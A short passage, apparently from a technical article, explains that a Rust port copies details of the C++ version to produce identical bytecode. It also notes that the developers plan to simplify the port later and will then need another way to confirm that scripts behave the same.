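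To meet the strict requirement for identical bytecode, the Rust version copies details of the C++ version, such as how it assigns temporary storage. Kling acknowledges that the result isn't natural Rust. The developers plan to simplify it once they are comfortable retiring the C++ version. They will then have no maintained C++ version to compare each change with, and if a simplification alters the bytecode, they will need another way to show that scripts still behave the same.
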